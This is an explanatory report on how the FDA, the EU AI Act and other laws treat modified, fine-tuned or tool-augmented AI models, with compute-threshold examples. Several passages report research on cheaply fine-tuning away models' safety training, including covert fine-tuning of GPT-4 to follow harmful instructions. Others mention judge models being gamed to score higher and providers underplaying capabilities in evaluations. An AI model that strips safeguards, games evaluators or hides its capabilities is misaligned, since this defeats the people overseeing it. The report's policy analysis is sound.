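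In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on a discussion paper about regulating medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text, images or other content (FDA, 2026). A summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), distinguishes updates by the manufacturer, evolution of the model itself and updates by an outside developer. According to Innolitics, the agency suggests retesting a changed device on the abilities it had to show before release, with a change control plan as one possible mechanism. The manufacturer would test the finished product, not the language model alone.

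The agency also proposes a voluntary confidential file in which a model's developer could describe its training data and known failures and commit to announcing updates. Device manufacturers could then refer to the file in their own applications. But a developer with millions of customers gains little from disclosing this information for a few medical ones, and the agency asks how to make the file useful when developers have "limited incentive to disclose".

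*GenAI*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports more than 500 comments with competing advice. Covington thinks formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published a discussion paper on changes to AI devices in 2019 and its final guidance on change control plans more than five years later.

A newer problem arises when manufacturers use one language model to judge versions of another and release the version with the highest score. The model may learn to score higher without helping patients more. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA's guidance on change control plans sets no validation thresholds for such judges. It proposes that manufacturers arrange an independent evaluation of the clinical effect of each update selected this way, even when a plan already covers the update. The paper acknowledges that the evidence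 is early and that its proposals need testing. The precaution still seems sensible, because under a plan that relies on a flawed judge, the same mistake would pass with every update.

Some systems are too open-ended for a plan to list all their changes in advance. Freyer and colleagues give the example of an agent that consults a medical literature database. The database gains new articles all the time, so the agent's answers can change even when its manufacturer changes nothing. A plan could limit which databases the agent may search and which actions it may take, and require a clinician to approve any treatment, but it could not list what the agent will conclude from future articles.

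## Fine-tuning and the one-third compute test

A bank that fine-tunes a language model on its own documents changes both the model and the product built on it. The tests for high-risk systems still apply to the product, but the bank may also become the provider of a GPAI model. A GPAI provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

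### A significant change

According to Recital 97 of the AI Act, a company can modify or fine-tune a GPAI model into a new model, but the Act does not specify when this happens. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Such changes are hard to measure, so the Commission's indicator is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

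CMS's *General-purpose AI models* treats significant change as the core test and the one-third figure as a rule of thumb. The European Commission's published answers to common questions make the figure sound more like a fixed line, saying that modifiers become providers only in exceptional cases, "specifically when" they exceed one third. The readings lead to different results for a small fine-tune that greatly changes a model's behaviour. The first fits the guidelines better, because they call the figure indicative and require a case-by-case assessment. In practice, a company far below one third has little reason to expect the Commission to act.

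The European Commission chose a relative threshold because training compute is roughly proportional to a model's size multiplied by the amount of training data. Training on the same new data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one, so a fixed threshold would treat the two differently. The Commission also expects a modification above one third to involve enough new data to matter for copyright. If the base model poses a systemic risk, the Commission thinks its provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change that risk.

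The high threshold is also meant to protect businesses that adapt other companies' models. In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson says that many European businesses do not develop their own general-purpose models. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the criterion, but expects the number to grow as companies use more compute to modify models.

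The figures appear unchanged in 2026. Mayer Brown's July 2026 summary still gives 10^23 FLOP as the indicator for a GPAI model. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has also published answers on how duties change when another company modifies a model. The Commission plans to review the guidelines as technology and the market develop.

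### When the original figure is unknown

A modifier may not know how much compute the original developer used. Providers must give authorities, on request, documentation that includes a model's computational resources, but the European Commission does not list compute among the information for companies that build on the model.

If the modifier cannot be expected to know the base model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the European Commission uses a legal threshold instead. The modifier's limit is then a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3×10^24) for a base model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3×10^22) for any other GPAI model.

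These fallbacks are usually stricter than the real test. If a developer trained a model with 9×10^24 FLOP, just under the systemic-risk line, and kept the figure secret, the threshold for an outsider modifying it would fall from 3×10^24 to 3.3×10^22 FLOP, a factor of 90. Companies planning a large modification therefore have a reason to choose a base model whose developer publishes its training compute.

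### What counts as training compute

For a model without systemic risk, the Commission's definition of training compute includes only the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. The Commission uses a broader definition for the cumulative total, which determines whether a model has passed 10^25 FLOP.

| Use of compute | Part of the cumulative total? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
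| Generating training data that is not public, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training existing weights that the developer merges into the model or starts from | Yes |
| Generating training data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) | No |
| Training a separate model that scores answers during training | No |
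| Training the larger "parent" model whose outputs a smaller model learns to imitate | No |

A developer can estimate compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time in seconds, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed it used. For many large language models, it can instead use the approximation C ≈ 6 × P × D, where C is the compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens (word fragments). The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30% if the developer documents its assumptions.

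### Two training runs on one base model

Suppose a developer trained a model with 70 billion parameters using 9×10^24 FLOP and published that figure, making the one-third threshold 3×10^24 FLOP. A law firm then fine-tunes the model on 300 million tokens of its own documents, about 2,500 books' worth. The formula gives 6 × 7×10^10 × 3×10^8, or about 1.3×10^20 FLOP, less than 1/20,000 of the threshold. On a single Nvidia H100 chip, the run would take about three days at the speed and utilisation the Commission assumes in its examples. The firm would need to train on around 7 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

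The threshold may have been much lower in the AI Office's April 2025 consultation draft. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines* puts it at around 3×10^21 FLOP, which is a third of the draft's compute threshold for general-purpose models and a thousandth of the final fine-tuning threshold for this base model. But Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* describes the draft threshold as a third of the original model's compute, the same as in the final version. The law firm's fine-tuning would have stayed below either figure.

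The second run uses reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training makes the kinds of attempts that score well more likely. The run takes 2×10^24 FLOP and brings the total to 1.1×10^25. The legal result depends on who does the training.

| Who trains the model | New compute | Share of the original | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law firm | 1.3×10^20 | 0.0014% | 9×10^24 | Not a provider |
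| Original provider | 2×10^24 | 22% | 1.1×10^25 | Presumed systemic risk |
| Outside company | 2×10^24 | 22% | 1.1×10^25 | Below the indicator, so normally not a provider |
| Outside company, larger run | 3.5×10^24 | 39% | 1.25×10^25 | Provider, probably with presumed systemic risk |

If the original provider does the training, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 FLOP or learning that it will. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* describes a formal process for contesting the classification, in which the provider can argue that its model is not among the most advanced. The provider of a model only 10% over the threshold may have a reasonable case, because the Commission considers how far a model exceeds it. But the provider must comply while the Commission decides, and it cannot win the argument on the basis of its safeguards.

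If an outside company does the same training, its compute stays under the one-third threshold and the company normally has no GPAI duties. Hacker and Holweg report that, under the April 2025 draft, an outsider would also have become a provider if the modification brought its combined compute with the base model above 10^25 for the first time. The final guidelines contain no such rule. Their specific provision on systemic risk covers only modifications to models already classified as having systemic risk.

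If the developer has not published its compute and the outsider cannot estimate it, the fallback threshold of 3.3×10^22 applies. The run is 60 times that figure, so the outsider becomes a provider. It would also have to count the base model's compute towards its own total, because the cumulative total includes the compute behind any existing weights a developer starts from. It could therefore be responsible for a model above 10^25 without knowing it.

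It can also be unclear who counts as the modifier, for example when a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's online interface. The European Commission regards control over the model's weights as a potentially important factor. If the developer keeps the weights, the fine-tuning might count as the developer's own work, so a customer's request could push the developer's model over the systemic-risk threshold.

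A single outsider can bring a model's total to 10^25 FLOP without using more than a third of the original compute only if the base model used between 7.5×10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. Several companies modifying a model in turn can do so from a smaller base. If three companies each add 30% of the original compute, they nearly double the total without any of them passing one third. Hacker and Holweg supported the draft's combined rule because it would stop companies from avoiding the systemic-risk duties by splitting development among several actors.

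### Later versions by the original provider

The original provider's reinforcement learning counts towards the same total because the European Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as a single model. Pre-training is the long first stage that gives a model its general abilities. The model's lifecycle begins with that run and includes all later work by the provider or on its behalf, before or after release, so a provider cannot keep extra training out of the total by hiring a contractor to do it. The Commission took this broad view because developers compress, merge and distil models in overlapping steps, which makes it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins.

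Under the AI Office's consultation draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), a provider's modification of its own model would have counted as a distinct model if it used more than about 3×10^21 FLOP. The provider would have needed separate documentation and a separate summary of training data for it. Orrick notes that in the final version, the compute threshold for new models applies only to downstream companies.

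Because all versions count as one model, giving a new version a new name does not reset the compute total. The provider does not have to start a new file for each release, but it must keep its documentation up to date. If the model poses a systemic risk, the provider must also assess that risk continuously.

The rule can also favour the original provider. For models released before 2 August 2025, the Commission applies the 2027 deadline to the model's whole lifecycle. A developer that released a model in June 2025 and greatly extended its training in 2026 could therefore still rely on the later deadline. If another developer did the same training, using more than one third of the original training compute, it would be releasing a new model in 2026 and would have to comply immediately.

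Distillation, in which a company trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, is harder to classify when the company is an outsider. The company does not have to count the compute that went into the larger model. Hacker and Holweg would generally treat the smaller model as entirely new, even if it behaves much like the original. If the new model is general enough, the company would then have a provider's full duties, instead of duties limited to a modification.

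### What a modifier has to do

If a modifier becomes a provider, Recital 109 limits its duties to the modification. Suppose a company uses 4×10^24 FLOP to train the example model further on licensed medical texts. Its technical documentation covers that run, and its copyright policy and data summary cover only those texts. A modifier based outside the EU must normally also appoint a representative in the EU.

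This limit helps much less if the base model already poses a systemic risk. The European Commission presumes that the modified model does too, so the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the extra duties for such models, including testing. Tests for dangerous capabilities cover the whole model, so the modifier cannot easily test only its own changes.

A company may have no GPAI duties if it uses the modified model only internally, but this exception is narrow. The European Commission considers a model to be on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A manufacturer could probably use a heavily modified model to translate its old archives without taking on these duties. An insurer could not rely on the exception if the model handled customers' claims, nor could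 an employer that used it to assess staff.

Becoming a provider may also affect a company's liability for harm. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 2026, a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can be liable as a manufacturer. Hacker and Holweg argue that anyone who becomes a provider under the AI Act should count as a manufacturer under the directive, though only for defects in the part it changed. The directive covers death, injury and damage to consumers' property or data, but not discrimination or defamation.

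### Small runs with large effects

Compute measures how much training a modifier did, which can be a poor guide to how much the model changed. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reviews experiments in which researchers cheaply removed models' safety training while largely preserving their capabilities. One team covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's own interface to make it act on harmful instructions. Another found that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets could also weaken a model's safeguards, so a company could do this without noticing.

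Small modifications can also add skills. Williams and colleagues cite research that measured such gains by how much extra training compute would produce the same improvement on benchmarks. Most of the techniques studied improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, although fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. One per cent is about a thirtieth of the Commission's threshold. Some techniques, such as giving a model tools or better prompts, can improve it without further training.

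This research shows that small modifications can make models more dangerous, but not how often modified models cause harm. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases of a modified model causing concrete harm, perhaps because harm is difficult to trace to a particular modification. Much of the research also used models from 2023 and 2024, so its results may not apply to the safeguards of current models.

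The gap in the law exists regardless of how common such cases are. Hacker and Holweg describe an organisation that fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech and releases the resulting chatbot. If the organisation does not become a provider, nobody has to assess the modified model, because the original provider did not do the fine-tuning and producing hate speech does not by itself make the chatbot a high-risk system.

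The Commission acknowledges that compute is an imperfect measure, but argues that providers can estimate it fairly easily, while requiring every modifier to test for behavioural changes would heavily burden small companies. That is a good reason to have a compute threshold, but a weaker one for ignoring what a company already knows about its modification. For example, a company that deliberately removes a model's refusals knows without expensive testing that it has changed the model's risks.

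### Adding a scan of the consequences

Hacker and Holweg propose a combined test and reject two simpler ones. Treating every fine-tune as substantial unless thorough testing showed that the risks were materially unchanged would overburden small modifiers. Relying on compute alone would miss dangerous changes that need little training.

Under the proposed "compute and consequence scanning" test, a company that exceeds the one-third compute threshold would normally become a provider. A company below the threshold would still have to consider what could go wrong because of its modification. This step draws on failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that ranks possible failures by severity, likelihood and how easily people can detect them. If the scan revealed a major new risk, the company would become a provider despite using little compute.

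| Modification | Likely result under their test |
|---|---|
| Letting a model search an ordinary company archive | Not a provider |
| Letting it search the files of a nuclear oversight agency | Possibly a provider |
| Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data | Not a provider |
| Fine-tuning on news reports, so that it falsely accuses a real person of a crime | Provider |
| Training a chatbot on human feedback that omits warning signs of psychological distress | Provider |
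| Altering the weights so that the model stops refusing dangerous requests | Provider |

Hacker and Holweg base the test on an analogy with Article 25, which makes companies providers when they substantially modify high-risk systems. They acknowledge the counterargument that legislators may have limited Article 25 to high-risk systems to keep GPAI duties mainly on original developers. They reply that Recital 109 refers to duties along the value chain when a company modifies a model, which would make little sense if only the original provider had duties.

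The test is most useful when the base model poses a systemic risk, because a new provider would have to evaluate the modified model and reduce its risks. For other models, becoming a provider mostly means more documentation. In the news example, the company would have to summarise its training data, which might help someone find the cause of the false accusation, but it would not have to test the model for similar errors or correct them.

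Hacker and Holweg see a similar problem in a maintenance assistant that relies on outdated manuals and endangers workers. They would not make its developer a GPAI provider, because even the evaluations required for systemic-risk models might not reveal that the manuals were wrong. They think liability law and the rules for high-risk systems would handle that case better. The same argument could apply to the false accusation, which data protection and defamation law already address.

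### Rules for developers, modifiers or neither

Before the Commission published its guidelines, Williams and colleagues asked more broadly who should be responsible for the risks of modified models. They compared three policies, which governments can combine.

| Policy | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate modifiers directly | The regulator can act against the company that created the risk | Many small companies come under the rules, often without enough access to the base model to assess it |
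| Make original developers reduce the risks of modification | The rules apply to a few well-resourced companies | Developers cannot foresee every modification or control models that anyone can download |
| Rely on liability law and voluntary guidance | No new regulatory regime | Liability law acts only after harm, and companies can ignore guidance |

Under the second policy, a regulator might require developers to screen customers, monitor fine-tuning, or block runs that use more than 10% of the original compute unless they carry out extra checks. Williams and colleagues warn that developers might respond by prohibiting all modifications, which would increase their market power. Many of these controls would be impractical for models with openly available weights.

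They nonetheless recommend starting with duties for original developers and voluntary guidance for both groups. Governments would monitor harm from modified models and regulate modifiers only if those measures proved insufficient. The test they sketch for that case would apply only if the base model was already regulated. It would cover modifiers that had knowingly or intentionally altered the model's safeguards in a significant way. It would also cover those with other reasons to believe they might have created an unacceptable risk, such as a warning from the original developer, a large gain in a dangerous field or substantial use of compute. Covered modifiers would have to register and show either that the risk remained acceptable or that they had taken effective measures to reduce it.

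This test would cover a company that used 1.3×10^20 FLOP to remove the safeguards from a regulated model, but the Commission's indicator would not. The test probably wouldn't cover a company that weakened the safeguards by accident, unless the company had some warning of the danger.

The test also might not cover an outsider that took a base model from 9×10^24 to 1.1×10^25 FLOP. If the rules applied only to models above 10^25 FLOP, the base model would not be regulated, so the test would exclude the outsider at its first step. A rule based on combined compute, like the one in the April 2025 draft, would cover that case.

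## Systemic risk from tools, scaffolding and longer reasoning

The one-third rule and the 10^25 FLOP presumption both depend on how much computation went into training. A company can make a model more capable without further training by connecting it to a web browser, improving the scaffolding around it or letting it reason for much longer before it answers. These changes don't add to the training computation, so they usually don't change the model's legal status.

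### What the training count leaves out

The developer of the 70-billion-parameter model in the previous section trained it with 9×10^24 FLOP. Generating one token takes roughly two operations per parameter, or 1.4×10^11 FLOP. An answer of 1,000 tokens therefore takes about 1.4×10^14 FLOP, and the same answer after 100,000 tokens of reasoning takes about a hundred times as much. If customers asked for ten million answers with that much reasoning a day, the developer would use 10^25 FLOP to generate them in about ten weeks, and none of that compute would count towards the threshold.

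Computation used to generate reasoning for users does not count toward the threshold, but it would count if the developer generated the same reasoning texts as private training data for the model's next version. A developer that wants to stay under the threshold therefore has some reason to spend its computation on longer answers instead of further training.

### Gains without retraining

Williams and colleagues cite an estimate that most such techniques improve capabilities as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would. The estimate comes from *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023). They reviewed published results on tool use, prompting methods, scaffolding, choosing the best of several answers, and generating better data, and found that some techniques were equivalent to more than a twentyfold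 increase.

On that measure, a technique with a fivefold gain would make the example model perform like one trained with 4.5×10^25 FLOP, although its training compute for legal purposes would still be 9×10^24 FLOP. The comparison holds only for the benchmark in question. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and the gains from several techniques do not necessarily multiply.

When OpenAI released its o4-mini model in April 2025, it reported scores on that year's AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students. The model scored 92.7% without tools and 99.5% when it could run Python code. Code is unusually helpful in a contest where every answer is a number, and the gain may be smaller in work that is harder to check.

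In December 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test made of visual puzzles, tried an early version of OpenAI's o3 on 100 puzzles with two different amounts of computation. The model scored 75.7% with six samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024, which took about 172 times as much computation.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an open model on 1,000 worked examples, then made it reason for longer by blocking the end of its reasoning and inserting the word "Wait" instead. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 50% to 57%, a gain of two problems out of 30.

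More reasoning does not always help. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran agents 21,730 times, using nine models on nine benchmarks. A higher reasoning setting lowered accuracy in most of their comparisons. These experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, so the effects may differ in size for current models. They still show that the gain depends heavily on the task, so a regulator could not correct the training figure by adding a fixed allowance for tools or reasoning.

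Tools and scaffolding also complicate the legal assessment, because they belong to the system while the rules on systemic risk apply to the model. The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) commissioned several outside studies on how to classify models. One of them, *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), argues that an assessor should look beyond the model to the system-level components that influence its capabilities. It leaves open how much those components should count.

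### Classing a model below the threshold

Under Article 51(1)(a), a GPAI model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, whatever its training compute. Passing 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model meets this condition. The European Commission considers that the provider's duties begin as soon as the model meets it, but its guidelines tie the duty to notify to compute alone. If a model trained with 8×10^24 FLOP caught up with the leading models, its provider would have to assess and reduce systemic risks but would not have to notify the Commission.

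Few models below the threshold are likely to catch up with leading models in this way. Leading models use about 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Even a twentyfold gain would bring the example model to the equivalent of 1.8×10^26 FLOP, and the makers of leading models also use tools and scaffolding. Better training methods could narrow the gap further.

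The comparison is also relative, because the Commission expects the level that counts as "high-impact capabilities" to rise as models improve. A model that could help an attacker as much as the best models of 2025 might therefore not meet the test in 2027. For someone worried about a specific danger, such as cyberattacks, this gap is more serious than the missing FLOP.

The Commission can also designate a model under Articles 51(1)(b) and 52(4) if the model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII lists the criteria the Commission must consider, and changes in tools, scaffolding or reasoning affect only some of them.

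| Annex XIII criterion | Effect of better tools, scaffolding or longer reasoning |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | None |
| Quality or size of the training data | None |
| Training compute, or its cost, duration or energy use | None |
| Types of input and output | Usually none |
| Benchmarks and evaluations, including adaptability, autonomy, scalability and the tools the model can use | Direct |
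| Impact on the EU market through reach, presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Indirect, if a better product attracts customers |
| Number of registered end users | Indirect, for the same reason |

The criterion on benchmarks gives the Commission a clear basis for considering an agent's abilities, but it is less clear whose tools count. Suppose a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, and an unrelated company builds excellent agent software around it. If the Commission designated the model because of what the combination could do, the duties would fall on the developer, who cannot withdraw the software or the copies already downloaded. The other company has not trained anything, so the compute test for modifiers would not make it a provider of the model. It might still have duties for its agent as a system, depending on the agent's purpose.

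A model that reaches 10,000 business users is presumed to meet only one of the criteria the Commission weighs, so this does not by itself give it systemic-risk status. A designated provider must comply as soon as the Commission informs it of the decision.

The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The experts were appointed on 1 June 2026, according to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, so this route is new in practice. Under Article 90 (reproduced on ai-act-law.eu), the panel can send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a GPAI model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions in Article 51. The alert must give the panel's reasons and describe the facts. The AI Office may then assess the matter after informing the AI Board, which represents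 the member states.

Alerts matter most below the threshold, where the Commission receives no notification. According to the European Commission's *Recital 163* page, the panel can ask the Commission to require documents or information from a provider, so it doesn't have to rely on public benchmarks.

The European Commission links designation, by cross-reference, to alerts about a concrete risk under Article 90(1)(a), although Article 90(1)(b) covers suspected systemic-risk status. A provider could therefore argue that an alert under Article 90(1)(b) is not a proper basis for designation. That argument would probably achieve little, because the Commission could designate the same model on its own initiative.

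### Leaving the class

A provider that contests the 10^25 FLOP presumption needs evidence that "manifestly" calls it into question, which can include actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission also strongly advises providers to include other information relevant to capability, such as expected tool use and context length. A provider that planned to sell its model inside an agent but reported only benchmark scores obtained without tools would leave out information the Commission has asked for.

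If the Commission accepts the arguments, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially. For example, the Commission might accept in 2027 that a model trained with 1.1×10^25 FLOP was not among the most advanced, mainly because it was poor at long programming tasks. If the provider released new scaffolding in 2028 that doubled the model's success on those tasks, it would probably have to notify the Commission again, even though it had done no further training. The Commission could then reverse its decision.

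A provider of a designated model can request reassessment no earlier than six months after the designation. The request must include objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

This procedure covers models that the Commission designated under Annex XIII. The guidelines describe no equivalent for a model that entered the class because of its compute and whose provider did not contest this at the time. Such a model could fall far behind newer ones and keep its status, while a designated model with the same abilities could lose it. The Commission may well reconsider in practice, but the provider has no clear right to request this.

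The Commission can also change the thresholds, or add benchmarks and indicators, through a delegated act, a type of legislation it adopts itself. The European Parliament and the member states normally have three months to object. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the JRC, proposes reviewing the threshold regularly, with continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups. It also suggests that a provider can be certain enough of passing the threshold to have to notify the Commission when it commits resources to pre-training.

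The threshold so far remains 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission has a channel for notifications and reassessment requests. By early December 2026, it did not appear to have announced any designation, successful rebuttal or reassessment, and no alert from the panel appeared to be public, though some cases may have stayed confidential. The AI Office has only recently begun to use its powers. It sent its first formal requests for information to GPAI providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

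### What the Code of Practice asks of models already classed

New tools and longer reasoning have more definite consequences for a model that already has systemic risk. Providers can show that they comply by using the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up and the Commission published in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

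Appendix 3.2 of the chapter covers elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full capabilities during testing. Evaluators have to adapt the scaffolding, tools, prompts and inference compute so that they do not underestimate the model. Their setup should match what realistic misusers could achieve and how the provider expects people to use the model. A provider that plans to sell a programming agent with command-line access therefore cannot rely on tests in a chat window.

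Under Measure 1.2, providers are to run lighter evaluations between full ones, at trigger points they choose. A trigger can be a date, a stage of development, or an increase in either inference compute (the computation a model uses to answer) or what the model has access to.

Measure 7.6 covers the Model Report, the document in which the provider explains to the AI Office why it considers the model's systemic risks acceptable. The provider must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification no longer holds in some material way. Examples include

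- a material change in the model's capabilities through further training, additional tools or more inference compute;
- a material change in how people use the model or in the AI systems that contain it;
- serious incidents or near misses with the model or a similar one;
- developments that cast doubt on the earlier evaluations.

If the provider makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment and update the report before releasing the change. Providers also update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

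Suppose a provider raises its model's reasoning limit from 100,000 to a million tokens and lets it run code on remote servers. If the original report argued that the risk was acceptable because the model failed at multi-step cyberattacks, the change directly undermines that argument, and the provider should repeat the tests with the new limit and tools. If the argument depended mainly on blocking dangerous biology questions, the new limit may matter less, but the provider would still need to check that the block works when the model reasons for longer. A new chat window layout would not normally require an update to the report.

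The weak point is that the provider decides what counts as material. It has a commercial reason to consider a new tool minor, especially when the update would delay a release. Outside evaluators could make it harder to classify a tool as minor for that reason. In the European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November 2026, the AI Office announced a January workshop on "embedded evaluation". Under this approach, independent evaluators would get employee-like access to a provider's models, staff and documents over an extended period. They could then see a planned change before its release and judge the provider's reasons for treating it as minor.

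The Code binds only companies that have signed it. Other companies have to report to the AI Office how they intend to comply with the Act, and could propose different triggers.

### Changing the threshold or replacing it

Lowering the threshold would be the simplest way to cover more models whose tools make them more capable than their training compute suggests. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would easily cover the example model, but it would also cover many models that pose no unusual danger, and their providers would take on all the extra duties.

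David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thinks even 10^25 is too low. EconoTimes reports that he argued on 30 November 2026 that such a cutoff, about a hundred times below the leading models, would burden smaller developers and favour rivals with more money. He was responding to an appeal for federal safety legislation by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The criticism applies more strongly to the EU's presumption, which depends on compute alone, than to the proposal Anthropic had published in June.

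Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes duties for developers of models above 10^25 FLOP that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A start-up with a 2×10^25 FLOP model, $50 million in revenue and a small research budget would be exempt. The proposal would cover Anthropic itself, which has an interest in seeing its large competitors face the same costs.

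Anthropic accepts that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and that a capability threshold may then make sense. It also proposes that an agency review the criteria at least once a year. Developers would publish new safety documentation when they released a model materially more capable in a dangerous field than any of their earlier models, or one with materially weaker safeguards than a comparable model.

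Testing capabilities directly would address the problem more precisely. Burden and colleagues propose a method for deciding whether a model is general-purpose. It measures abilities in four areas, including comprehension and quantitative reasoning, partly by comparison with human performance. They set no numerical limits, and they want the method to stay relevant for about two years. A separate study in the JRC's collection covers how to identify high-impact capabilities.

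Unlike compute, the results of these tests depend on how hard the evaluator tries, and a provider that hopes to stay out of the class gains from mediocre scaffolding during the test. An authority could run its own tests, but that takes staff. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026. In a critique of OpenAI's proposals for governing frontier AI, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) finds that the measurement methods, threshold definitions and institutions for assessing models still largely have to be built.

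Another JRC study would give more weight to reach, the number of people who use a model directly. According to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, Paul Röttger, Dirk Hovy and their co-authors propose that providers send the AI Office monthly user figures. Providers with only a few thousand users would be exempt. Most companies already track these figures, which would help with risks that grow with the number of users, such as the spread of biased or misleading answers. The figures are little help in judging whether a few criminals can use a model with good scaffolding to break into a hospital's network. The study also acknowledges that regulators would need new expertise and might have to supervise more companies.

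Lawmakers could instead regulate companies. A Michigan bill drops the compute threshold and covers anyone who spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announces that state officials recommended in November 2026 that baseline safety standards apply to all AI companies. Such rules apply whether a company improves its product by training or by adding tools. A spending test would still miss a small team that built a powerful agent around someone else's model, and a rule for every company would have to be light enough for firms that pose almost no risk.

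Developers have also criticized compute thresholds. Cohere, which sells language models, argues in *The Limits of Thresholds* that factors other than compute affect what a model can do, and that factors other than capability affect how risky it is. Both points are correct, though Cohere would also benefit from fewer obligations. CERRE (2025) makes a more legal objection, that the Act began with a technologically neutral definition of AI systems that depended on context, and that using a single number for models departs from that approach.

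Heim and Koessler (2024) make the best-known defence of training compute as a regulatory metric in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They argue that it is currently the most suitable metric for finding models that deserve further scrutiny, because it correlates with capabilities and risks, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. They would not use it to decide which safeguards a model needs. They wrote in May 2024, a few months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. The correlation with capability has since become less reliable, as developers have shifted more computation to the time when models answer.

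Their argument about timing has held up better. The European Commission expects a provider to estimate its training compute before the large pre-training run starts. At that point there is no model to test and no users to count, and nobody knows which tools companies will connect to the model two years later. A compute threshold can identify the developers that should talk to the regulator early, and it requires little more of them than a calculation, but it cannot show when a once harmless model has become dangerous.

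To catch capability gains from new tools, scaffolding or longer reasoning, a regulator needs a second trigger that applies after release. The Code of Practice has one for models already classified as posing systemic risk, but for models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, the law mostly relies on the Commission or the scientific panel noticing a change. The Commission could ask providers of models somewhat below the threshold to report large gains from new tools or longer reasoning, without imposing the full set of systemic-risk duties. But the provider of a downloadable model may never learn of such a gain, because the company that built the scaffolding may be the only one to have tested the combination.

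## How laws in the United States and South Korea treat modified models

Suppose a company downloads an open model trained with 9.5×10^25 FLOP and trains it further with another 10^25 FLOP. In the EU, the company would normally have no duties as a model provider, because it added about 11% to the original compute, below the one-third indicator. In California, the same training brings the model's total past 10^26 FLOP, the threshold for the state's law on the most advanced models. Colorado's law has no compute test, and South Korea's combines compute with other criteria.

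### What is in force in December 2026

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and the National Law Review lists its reporting duties among those already in effect. South Korea's AI Basic Act and its Enforcement Decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters. The Korean science ministry has said it will wait a year before imposing fines.

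New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026 (the law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

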